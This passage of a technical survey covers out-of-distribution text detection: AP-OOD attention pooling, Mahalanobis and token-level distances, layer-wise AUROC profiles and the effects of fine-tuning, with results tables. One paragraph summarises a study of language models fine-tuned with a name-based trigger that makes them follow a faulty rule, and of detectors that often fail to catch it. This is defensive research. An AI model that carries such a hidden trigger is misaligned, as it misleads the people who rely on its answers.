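In the artificial example, a single query $w = (1, 1)$ with $\beta = 1$ separates the ID and OOD texts. The tokens of an ID text have projections of 2 and −2, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so $a \approx 1.93$. The reference $b$ is also about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a projection of 0, so $a = 0$ and the squared distance is about 3.7. Hofmann and colleagues trained a single query on ID texts alone and got perfect separation, although they based the weights on Euclidean distance rather than projections for this two-dimensional case.

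The full method can give each head several queries, with one softmax over all pairs of tokens and queries. In the main experiments, the number of heads times the number of queries per head equals $D$, so AP-OOD has as many parameters as the covariance matrix has entries.

### Training the queries

The transformer stays frozen while the queries are trained on ID texts. For one query per head, the loss over $N$ texts is

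$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\text{AP}}(\text{text } i) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls ID texts towards the reference. Alone, it would be useless, because setting every query to zero makes all distances zero. The log-norm term prevents this by growing without limit as a query shrinks towards zero. If the pooled projections follow a Gaussian distribution, the loss for each head is twice the negative log-likelihood of the training texts, apart from a constant.

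With plain averaging, the best length for a query in a direction with variance $\lambda$ is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is the scaling in the Mahalanobis distance. When $\beta$ is positive, a longer query sharpens the attention, so its length affects the pooling as well as the scale. After training, the log-norm term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

When $\beta = 0$, every exponential equals 1, so each token has weight $1/n$ and $a_j$ is the projection of the ordinary mean. If all texts have the same length, $b_j$ is the projection of the average of those means. (Otherwise, longer texts count for more in the corpus-wide pool.) With $D$ linearly independent heads, the formula is then a Mahalanobis distance, and it is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance if the queries are the scaled eigenvectors above.

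However, training at $\beta = 0$ may not find those eigenvectors. The loss treats each head separately, and a head's minimum loss along a direction with variance $\lambda$ is $1 + \log\lambda$. This is lowest in the direction of least variance, so several heads can converge on the same direction. In the summarisation experiment below, AP-OOD trained with $\beta = 0$ missed 58.64% of OOD texts on average, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 39.69%. A fair test of what attention adds therefore compares AP-OOD with the ordinary distance rather than with its own $\beta = 0$ version.

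### Summarisation, translation and the Pile

The main experiment used PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder summarisation model, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on the token vectors of 100,000 ID texts. They compared it with mean pooling followed by Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map ID vectors into a tight sphere.

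The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of OOD texts missed, for vectors from the encoder.

| OOD texts | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 92.16 | 74.20 | 12.88 |
| Newsroom (news) | 64.02 | 36.05 | 5.78 |
| Reddit posts | 2.43 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Samsum (chat dialogues) | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 39.69 | 27.84 | 4.67 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two news collections. These are mostly background shifts, since the task is still news summarisation but the publisher is different. Reddit posts and dialogues were already easy to detect from the mean.

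The same methods can instead use the decoder's vectors for the generated summary. With these vectors, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 16.26%, compared with 32.33% for Deep SVDD, but Deep SVDD did better on Newsroom (20.67% compared with 28.18%).

The gains were much smaller for a transformer trained to translate English into French. Over eight OOD datasets, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 75.25% on encoder vectors, compared with 80.27% for nearest neighbours, the best baseline. On decoder vectors, its average was 70.37%, compared with 77.08% for perplexity. AP-OOD still did worse than a baseline in some cases. On legal texts, its AUROC on decoder vectors was 0.574, compared with 0.650 for nearest neighbours. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version by Hofmann and colleagues gives slightly different averages for AP-OOD, 5.91% for summarisation and 68.13% for translation.

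The only decoder-only language model in the experiments was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards. The ID texts came from its training corpus, the Pile. The OOD texts were 4chan posts, tweets, company reports, articles on long Covid and clinical notes. AP-OOD reached an average AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity, the strongest baseline, and 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance.

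On 4chan posts the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.353, so the posts tended to lie closer to the training mean than ordinary Pile texts did. AP-OOD raised the AUROC to 0.880. Yet at the usual threshold, which wrongly flags 5% of Pile texts, it still missed 88.34% of the posts, compared with 72.66% for perplexity. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, and a corpus as varied as the Pile contains many strange texts of its own.

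### Settings, running cost and an earlier method

AP-OOD trains its queries without OOD examples, but Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of queries per head by checking which setting best detected texts from an auxiliary collection. For summarisation, this collection was C4, a large crawl of web pages. A user without such a collection would have to guess both values.

A poor guess at $\beta$ would probably do little harm for encoder vectors. Every positive value tested gave an average FPR95 between 3.96% and 25.42%, better than Deep SVDD's 27.84%. The choice matters more for decoder vectors. Values from 0.5 to 2 gave 16.55% to 18.55%, but the smallest positive value, about 0.03, gave 53.87%.

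Many heads with few queries each worked best. The average FPR95 on encoder vectors was 3.61% with 512 heads of two queries each and 30.39% with one head of 1,024 queries. Replacing the dot product in the attention weights with Euclidean distance, as in the artificial example, raised the average FPR95 from 3.96% to 46.68%. When Hofmann and colleagues used only the most anomalous head instead of summing over all heads, it rose from 5.91% to 10.50%.

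AP-OOD adds little computation. For 32 texts of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance. The PEGASUS encoder took 28 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. Rejecting unfamiliar texts before generation can therefore save far more time than the detector uses. The computation AP-OOD needs grows linearly with text length.

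Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that success on a few OOD datasets may not carry over to the many other texts a system could receive. They also note further problems with large language models, whose training data are often proprietary and so broad that it is hard to say what counts as OOD. The attention weights also explain little, since the researchers could rarely trace a text's anomaly to one token or a few in the examples they inspected.

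CVDD, an older method with a similar idea, shows how much results can depend on the data. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*. It also learns attention weights from normal texts alone. Each of its heads pools a text's word vectors into one vector, and training brings that vector close, by cosine distance, to a "context vector" learned for that head. A penalty, which AP-OOD's loss lacks, keeps the context vectors nearly perpendicular so that the heads pick up different themes.

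With GloVe word vectors and ten heads, CVDD beat a one-class SVM on plain means for five of seven Reuters news topics. On 20 Newsgroups it lost on five of six topics, in one case with an AUROC of 0.633 against 0.820. The best single head often did much better than the average over heads, but Ruff and colleagues needed the test labels to find it. *DATE* (2021), which trains a transformer by self-supervision, later improved on the best CVDD results on 20 Newsgroups by 13.5% and on the best one-class SVM results by 11.7%.

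### Scoring each token before averaging

A simpler way to keep differences between tokens is to compute a distance for every token and then average the distances. Let $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ be the mean and covariance of all the individual token vectors in the training texts, $z$ the mean of the new text's token vectors and $S$ their covariance around $z$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(h_i-\mu_t) = (z-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(z-\mu_t) + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_t^{-1}S\right).$$

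The first term on the right depends only on the mean. The second measures how the tokens spread around it, which mean pooling discards.

This alone solves the artificial example, without training any queries. Hofmann and colleagues gave each token coordinate a noise variance of 0.01, so the ID tokens have a variance of 2.01 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.01 perpendicular to it. The average squared distance is 2 for an ID token and about 200 for an OOD token.

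Averaging the distances also removes the tendency of short texts to score higher. If ordinary token vectors all come from the same distribution, the expected score is $D$ at any text length, although scores still vary more for short texts.

The weakness of averaging token distances is that it scores each token separately. If both tokens of a text lie near (1, 1), each looks ordinary, but no training text contains that pair. The averaged distance would miss this anomaly. A Mahalanobis distance on the means would easily catch it, because the text's mean is near (1, 1) and all the training means are close to (0, 0).

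Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested averaged token distances on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They wanted to detect wrong or poor answers, not unfamiliar text, so the evidence for OOD detection is indirect. They fitted the mean and covariance to tokens from answers that had passed a quality check, which requires labelled or automatically graded answers. On two of the datasets, this filtering improved their measure by 0.2 to 0.3, where 0 is a random ranking of answers and 1 is a perfect one.

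Distances computed from averaged token vectors mostly scored near or below zero. Computing a distance for each token and then averaging those distances did better on every dataset except SamSum, where the methods were about equal. Hofmann and colleagues did not include averaged token distances among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of AP-OOD's advantage comes from learned attention and how much from measuring each token's distance before averaging.

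Vazhentsev and colleagues also computed both scores at every layer. Distances from averaged vectors usually worked best at the last layer, whereas averaged token distances worked best in the middle layers, except on SamSum and on the multiple-choice test MMLU with Gemma.

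## How well each layer separates unfamiliar text

A layer profile plots a detector's AUROC against the depth of the layer it uses. Researchers make one by repeating the same detection experiment at every layer.

1. Run the ID training texts through the model and keep the pooled vector from every layer.
2. Fit the distance separately at each layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, this means computing new means and a new covariance matrix each time.
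3. Score the same ID test texts and the same OOD texts at every layer.
4. Compute one AUROC per layer and plot the values from the first layer to the last.

A 12-layer BERT model produces all 12 sets of vectors in one pass. Distances at different layers can differ greatly in size, but this doesn't affect the comparison because AUROC depends only on how each layer ranks the texts.

A profile applies to one model, one pooling rule, one distance and one pair of ID and OOD datasets. Drawing a profile requires labelled OOD texts, as does finding the oracle layer.

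### BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues reported results for every layer of BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They computed the score at each layer with a one-class SVM on the pooled vectors rather than with a distance. The table gives the AUROC for about half of BERT's layers.

| Layer | SST, CLS | SST, mean | CLINC150, CLS | CLINC150, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (last) | 0.927 | 0.817 | 0.615 | 0.602 |
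| 11 | 0.888 | 0.663 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| 9 | 0.855 | 0.507 | 0.568 | 0.565 |
| 7 | 0.858 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.543 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.635 | 0.609 | 0.646 |

With SST film reviews as ID, the last layer is best for both models and both pooling rules. Scores rise fairly steadily across layers with CLS pooling, but not with mean pooling. With mean pooling, BERT drops from 0.817 at the last layer to 0.663 one layer below, and is at chance by layer 9. RoBERTa stays between 0.67 and 0.71 for the first 11 layers and then jumps to 0.878.

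On CLINC150, separation is weak at every layer and varies little between layers. No combination of model, pooling rule and layer scores above 0.646. With CLS pooling, BERT does best at layer 7 and RoBERTa at layer 8, while with mean pooling they do best at layers 1 and 2, respectively.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that BERT's lower layers capture surface features, its middle layers syntax and its top layers meaning. Their own layer-by-layer results don't match these findings well. The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 differ from the supported ones mainly in meaning, but the mean separates them best in layers near the bottom. In the SST test, the top layer separates the OOD texts best, even though they come from other sources and differ in style as well as topic.

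BERT's best single layer for CLINC150 wrongly placed an out-of-scope request for help with simple algebra among the most familiar quarter of the test requests. The request opens with "can you tell me how to", and Xu and colleagues explain that this sentence pattern is frequent in the training data. Since the best layer was the first one, with mean pooling, the familiar opening words alone might have had the same effect.

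As on SST, the weak results may be partly due to applying the SVM to raw vectors. When the SVM was given the 12 layer-wise Mahalanobis distances instead, the AUROC on CLINC150 rose to 0.767 for BERT and 0.786 for RoBERTa.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

The SST-2 profiles in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* cover three scores: Mahalanobis distance, maximum cosine similarity and integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth. IRW depth projects the vectors onto many random directions. For each direction, it finds the share of training vectors on either side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. It then averages these smaller shares across all directions. A text outside the cloud of training vectors has a depth near zero.

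The best layer depends on both the OOD dataset and the score, and is rarely the last. A similar pattern appeared in a BERT model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion. When an anomaly detector was run on the Mahalanobis distances from all layers, the layers that contributed most to its decisions differed between two OOD datasets, and the last layer was not the top contributor for either.

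The paper shows how much worse the last layer does, but not how often. The researchers fine-tuned several BERT-type models and tested them on about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages. The first two columns below give their overall averages, and the third is the average of their separate last-layer results for nine English ID datasets.

| Score | Oracle layer | Last layer, overall figure | Last layer, mean of nine English datasets |
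|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Maximum cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| IRW depth | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Using the oracle layer improves the overall figures by only 0.03 with the Mahalanobis distance but by 0.24 with IRW depth. The average gain across the three scores is about 0.11, and three quarters of it comes from IRW depth.

The two sets of last-layer results are hard to reconcile. The Mahalanobis figures differ by 0.12 and the IRW figures by 0.10 in the opposite direction, whereas the English averages for the paper's other methods match to within about 0.04. The breakdown by language lists last-layer results only for English, and these equal the overall figures, so the oracle and last-layer results may cover different datasets. An oracle layer clearly helps, but the gain with the Mahalanobis distance could be from 0.03 to about 0.15.

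The last-layer baseline also looks weak in places. With SST-2 as the ID dataset, its average Mahalanobis AUROC is 0.72, while Chen and colleagues reached 0.919 with the CLS vector of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The studies used different models and OOD texts, and their SST-2 tests are not equally hard, because *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* counts IMDB, another set of film reviews, as OOD. That paper also uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, which is harder to estimate than a shared one. A poor estimate at the last layer would make the other layers look better by comparison.

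### Do intermediate layers really beat the last?

At least one other layer can easily beat the last one by chance. In a 12-layer model, the last layer is compared with 11 others, and the oracle picks the best layer using the same test results that measure its lead. If all 12 layers were equally good and only chance decided their order, the last would come first in one test out of 12 on average.

Chance also inflates the size of the lead. Suppose that all the layers have the same true AUROC, that each measured value has a standard error of $\sigma$, and that the errors at any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation is usually positive because every layer scores the same texts. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of 12 layers will beat the last by an average of

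$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\ell} A_\ell - A_{12}\right] \approx 1.63\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $A_\ell$ is the measured AUROC at layer $\ell$.

The CLINC150 test has 4,500 ID texts and 1,000 OOD texts, which gives the AUROCs in Xu and colleagues' profiles a standard error of about 0.01. By chance alone, the best layer would beat the last by an average of 0.016 if the layers' errors were independent, and by 0.008 if their correlation were 0.75. With CLS, BERT's layer 7 beats the last layer by 0.008, so that lead is not evidence of a real difference. The other three leads on CLINC150 are 0.044, 0.055 and 0.083, which sampling error is unlikely to explain.

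A larger test set reduces the error, but the best layer can still differ between datasets. Suppose that layer 4 has an AUROC of 0.95 on one OOD dataset and 0.75 on another, layer 8 has 0.75 and 0.95, and layer 12, the last, has 0.90 on both. An oracle that picks the best layer for each dataset beats the last layer by 0.05 on each. Yet the last layer is the best choice for a user who must pick one in advance, because it averages 0.90 and the others average 0.85.

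A fairer test is to choose the layer on one dataset and test it on another. The next table uses Xu and colleagues' results to show how much AUROC a detector loses this way, compared with using the best layer for the test dataset.

| Model and pooling | Layer chosen on SST | Loss on CLINC150 | Layer chosen on CLINC150 | Loss on SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | 12 | 0.008 | 7 | 0.069 |
| BERT, mean | 12 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.182 |
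| RoBERTa, CLS | 12 | 0.055 | 8 | 0.111 |
| RoBERTa, mean | 12 | 0.083 | 2 | 0.190 |

Using the last layer on CLINC150 lowers performance by 0.048 on average, while using CLINC150's best layers on SST lowers it by 0.138. The transfer to SST is a harsh test because both the ID and OOD texts change, but it shows the risk of copying a "best layer" from another paper.

No fixed middle layer wins consistently in these profiles either. Layer 7 is the only layer that beats the last in all four CLINC150 comparisons, by an average of 0.031, but it loses all four on SST by an average of 0.140. Over both datasets, both models and both pooling rules, the last layer has the highest average, 0.723, followed by layer 11 at 0.670. Two datasets are too few to settle the question. The 180 pairs in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* could provide much stronger evidence, but the published averages compare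 the last layer with the oracle and omit other fixed layers.

Researchers with labelled examples can avoid the bias by choosing the layer before they look at the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that recognises certain behaviours from a model's hidden states, and chooses the layer by comparing all 32 through cross-validation on the training data alone.

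A user of an OOD detector has no labelled OOD texts for choosing a layer. One substitute is to leave a class out of the training data, treat it as OOD and choose the layer that detects it best. This mimics a semantic shift, so the chosen layer might do badly on a background shift.

### Choosing a layer from unlabelled texts

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested whether the shape of the vectors at each layer can be used to find the best layer without labels. They studied 25 text models on 13 datasets for tasks such as classification and sentence similarity, but not OOD detection. They measured each layer's quality by the performance of a probe trained on its vectors.

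In 383 comparisons on encoders, the last layer was the best 23.5% of the time and among the top three 38.9% of the time. That is better than a layer picked at random, which in a 12-layer model would be the best 8.3% of the time and among the top three 25% of the time. The oracle layer (the best one in hindsight) beat the last layer by an average of 3.0 percentage points.

The best layer also depended on pooling, coming early in 61.1% of runs with mean pooling and late in 66.8% of runs with CLS. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CLINC150, where separation peaked at layers 1 and 2 with mean pooling and at layers 7 and 8 with CLS. On SST, however, it peaked at the last layer with either method.

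To choose a layer, Batra and colleagues add up four terms:

- how far the spread of the vectors across directions departs from a power law;
- the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the vectors use;
- stability, which is higher when no direction has almost no spread;
- a fixed preference for layers about four fifths of the way up.

The layer with the highest total beat the last by 1.2 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54. This is better evidence for intermediate layers than the oracle's 3.0-point gain, because the rule does not use the probe's results. Some bias may remain if the formula was designed using the same datasets. Among simpler rules, effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, and choosing the layer with the most even spread by one common measure lost 0.9.

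A detector could use the same rule, which needs only unlabelled ID texts. But a layer that helps a probe separate known classes may not place unfamiliar texts far from the training data.

### Decoder language models

The best-known layer profiles of decoder models measure embedding quality. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's vectors on 32 MTEB classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

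The result for individual tasks has the selection problem described above. But intermediate layers still scored better when Skean and colleagues averaged the scores of all 32 tasks at each layer. This is stronger evidence, because one fixed layer has to do well across many tasks and much of the chance variation averages out. The tasks did not include OOD detection. Clustering and reranking are the closest to it, because they compare vectors directly instead of training a classifier on them.

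*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later peak on MTEB. Quality improves from the early to the middle layers, falls, then recovers near the top. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not consistently from the very last. The results of both studies are evidence against always using the last layer, but they support different alternatives.

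Few studies have directly measured OOD detection in decoders. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) tested specialised language models, including EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA, at layers 7, 15 and 22. Its score is based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, rather than on a distance. Combining the three layers gave the best results, but layer 7 alone came close. Three layers are too few to show where in the network detection works best, and the result may not hold for distance-based scores.

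Researchers have computed Mahalanobis distances at every layer of a decoder for related problems. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that distances computed from averaged vectors usually detected wrong answers best at the last layer, so a middle layer chosen from the MTEB studies may not suit a mean-pooled Mahalanobis detector.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual behaviour rather than unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They then fitted Mahalanobis distances at each layer to trusted Alice prompts. No detector they tried worked well across all models and tasks.

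Their experiment also shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. With only two names, it could rely on the absence of "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each kind of behaviour, Mistral's results got worse or failed to improve on every task but one, and the declines were often large. An OOD profile can mislead in the same way. If all the OOD texts share a formatting mark or an unusual length, the layer that represents this feature most clearly will look best, even if it is poor at detecting other unfamiliar texts.

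### Evidence from images and TrustMix

Image research has found the same dependence on the type of anomaly. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) added artificial defects to medical images and found that no single layer worked best with the Mahalanobis distance for every kind of defect.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for ResNet18, an image classifier. The model's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, seemed promising for detecting images that had been altered but still showed familiar objects. This resembles a background shift in text, but only loosely, because early transformer layers hold different information.

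The last layer can also work best in image transformers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* repeated its experiment on a vision transformer fine-tuned on small photographs. The last layer was usually the best, and combining layers brought little or no benefit.

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) gradually replaces a model's prediction with a cautious default as the input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data grows. For deeper networks, it averages the distances from several layers. Ziomek and colleagues write that this gives a better OOD signal than the last layer alone, but they don't publish a comparison to support this.

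For DistilBERT, their only text model, they used just the final embeddings. They trained it to predict the scores of Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews from three other platforms. The rank correlation between the distance and the model's prediction error was weak, at 0.22 for Google Play, 0.27 for TripAdvisor and 0.09 for Yelp. Whether using DistilBERT's intermediate layers would raise these correlations remains untested.

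## How fine-tuning changes which layers are useful

Fine-tuning trains the last layer's CLS vector to separate the known classes, which can weaken features that don't help separate them. These often include length, word order and style, even though such features may be what shows that a text comes from a new source. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning makes the last layer better at detecting semantic shifts and worse at detecting background shifts, while earlier layers keep more general information.

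The training loss doesn't penalise those features, but they may still fade because BERT and RoBERTa rescale every hidden state to a roughly constant size. When the directions that separate the classes grow, the others have to shrink. This reduces an unfamiliar text's Mahalanobis distance only if the feature shrinks more than the other variation along the same direction. Suppose one coordinate records text length, ordinary texts have a standard deviation of 1 along it, and an unfamiliar text is 10 from their mean. If fine-tuning shrinks the whole coordinate to a tenth, the text is still ten standard deviations away. But if only the length signal shrinks to a tenth and unrelated variation keeps the standard deviation near 1, the text is about one standard deviation away and looks ordinary.

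*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured how much fine-tuning rearranges the vectors. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's mean vectors for the 20 Newsgroups classes were 1.5 degrees apart on average. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), they were about 90 degrees apart. Over the next nine epochs, the average angle between a text's vector and its class mean fell from 24 to 14 degrees.

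### The upper layers change most

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared each layer of the 12-layer BERT before and after fine-tuning. For a sample of 5,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens in both versions of the model and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the tokens kept the same arrangement.

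Fine-tuning hardly changed the layers near the input, but how far the changes extended towards the input depended on the task. After training on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. After training on SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, the model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Training on grammatical parsing changed the model from layers 4 and 5 upwards.

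Fine-tuning only the upper half of BERT's layers seems to be enough for sentiment classification. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) reports that BERT did at least as well on SST-2 when its bottom six layers were frozen during fine-tuning. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) also suggests that task-specific learning happens mainly in the upper layers, based on experiments that reset groups of layers in fine-tuned models to their pre-trained weights.

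A layer can keep its information even after fine-tuning changes it. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers stay close to their original state. Merchant and colleagues trained probes to recognise properties such as parts of speech and named entities, and fine-tuning mostly lowered the probes' scores by only 0.5 to 2 points. However, these probes used the vectors of individual words, while a detector usually uses one pooled vector for the whole text.

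### What the pooled vector loses

In a 2022 probing experiment, Chen and colleagues compared CLS pooling with mean pooling at the last layer of their SST-2 model. They also tested vectors averaged over all 12 layers. The table gives probe accuracy in percent.

| Token pooling | Layers | Sentence length | Word order | Top-level grammar | Average of ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | Last | 48.63 | 74.92 | 49.31 | 56.33 |
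| CLS | All, averaged | 67.74 | 78.88 | 49.53 | 59.22 |
| Mean | Last | 61.69 | 79.21 | 51.89 | 59.79 |
| Mean | All, averaged | 91.31 | 88.42 | 74.38 | 70.32 |

Averaging over layers alone raises the average accuracy by 2.9 points, and averaging over tokens alone raises it by 3.5. Doing both raises it by 14.0 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Much of the missing information must therefore be in the ordinary tokens' vectors below the last layer. Sentence length alone accounts for about 30% of the gain.

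All four rows describe fine-tuned models, so they don't show that fine-tuning removed the information. The last layer may have represented length poorly even before fine-tuning.

### Background shifts, semantic shifts and text length

Chen and colleagues then tested whether averaging vectors over all tokens and layers helps detect both kinds of shift. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each in-distribution dataset and compared Mahalanobis distances on these averaged vectors with distances on last-layer CLS vectors.

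| Main shift | ID texts (average length) | OOD texts (average length) | AUROC, last-layer CLS | AUROC, all tokens and layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 (19) | IMDB (230) | 0.699 | 0.976 |
| Background | SST-2 (19) | Customer Reviews (20) | 0.755 | 0.823 |
| Semantic | News Category, five classes (30) | News Category, other classes (29) | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| Semantic | CLINC150 (8) | CLINC150, out of scope (9) | 0.976 | 0.979 |

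CLINC150 is a weak test of any gain because last-layer CLS already scores close to perfect. News Category leaves more room for improvement, but the gain there is only 0.004. The averaged vectors help most with background shifts.

Text length could explain much of that difference. IMDB reviews are about 12 times as long as SST-2 reviews, and the averaged vectors encode length well. Customer Reviews, which cover products instead of films, are about as long as SST-2 reviews, and the gain on them is 0.068, compared with 0.277 on IMDB. Length can't explain the whole improvement, because some remains when the average lengths match. But among the three pairs with similar lengths, the only evidence for a special benefit on background shifts comes from one set of 1,000 product reviews.

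The cause may be that the average vector moves with text length, as Liu and Shu found in DeBERTa. The mean vectors of short texts also scatter more, but that cannot be the cause, because it makes long texts look more familiar, not less. Cutting the IMDB reviews to the length of SST-2 reviews would test whether the moving average is responsible.

### Detection during fine-tuning

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, compared the last layer of RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning, using class-wise Mahalanobis distances computed from its CLS vectors. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts that the detector missed when it accepted 95% of ID texts. GNOME is their method for combining the pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

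| Main shift | ID texts | OOD texts | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 0.01 | 91.28 | 0.04 |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 1.54 | 47.78 | 8.24 |
| Background | Twitter comments | Wikipedia comments | 44.40 | 88.49 | 53.36 |
| Background | Wikipedia comments | Twitter comments | 73.65 | 96.25 | 85.88 |
| Semantic | News Category | Other classes | 90.14 | 58.16 | 64.81 |
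| Semantic | AGNews | Other classes | 87.64 | 64.06 | 63.25 |
| Semantic | ROSTD (assistant requests) | Unknown requests | 31.33 | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| Semantic | CLINC150 | Out-of-scope requests | 73.30 | 12.26 | 14.94 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on all four background shifts and better on all four semantic shifts. On average, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large showed the same trade-off.

Results without fine-tuning vary widely within each group. They are nearly perfect for the two film-review pairs, where lengths differ twelvefold. For the comments, which average 17 tokens on Twitter and 68 on Wikipedia, the detector missed 44% and 74% of the unfamiliar texts. A model without fine-tuning therefore does not reliably detect every background shift.

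To find out why fine-tuning hurts detection, the researchers tracked RoBERTa as it trained on SST-2. Classification accuracy rose, but the AUROC for detecting IMDB texts fell, as did the accuracy of probes for sentence length and word order. This supports the idea that fine-tuning removes the information detection relies on. But many other properties of a network also change steadily during training, so the shared decline is only weak evidence that one drop caused the other.

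The team tested this more directly by trying to preserve the original features during fine-tuning. An optimiser designed to reduce forgetting lowered the average miss rate on background shifts from 81.0% to 78.4%, and a higher learning rate for the classification head lowered it to 76.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network lowered it to 60.3%, but raised the miss rate on semantic shifts from 33.9% to 41.6%. All three methods still missed far more background shifts than the original model, which missed 29.9%.

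GNOME keeps both models instead. If $d_{\text{pre}}$ is the distance in the original model and $d_{\text{ft}}$ the distance in the fine-tuned one, the combined anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right),$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID texts. This standardisation prevents the model with the larger distances from dominating the score, and it needs no OOD examples.

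GNOME missed 36.9% of texts on background shifts and 36.1% on semantic shifts. The better of its two models usually does slightly better than GNOME on each dataset, but nobody knows in advance which model that will be. Most of GNOME's extra computation is a second pass through a transformer. Combining two fine-tuned models takes about as much computation but still missed 81.4% of texts on background shifts, so the benefit comes from including the original model and not merely from combining two models.

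### RoBERTa without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues also used the first token's vector from RoBERTa-base. They took it from the output of the last transformer layer, before the classification head, and called this the "penultimate layer". The table shows how ordinary fine-tuning changed the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Not fine-tuned | 1 epoch | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
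| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.945 |
| News Category | Other classes | 0.550 | 0.829 | 0.887 |

On IMDB, fine-tuning for ten epochs instead of one raised classification accuracy only from 93.8% to 93.9%, while the share of SST-2 texts that the detector missed rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. Stopping early would reduce accuracy more on the other two datasets, where it was still well below its final level after one epoch. Training only the classification head would leave the hidden states unchanged, but on 20 Newsgroups this gave only about 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

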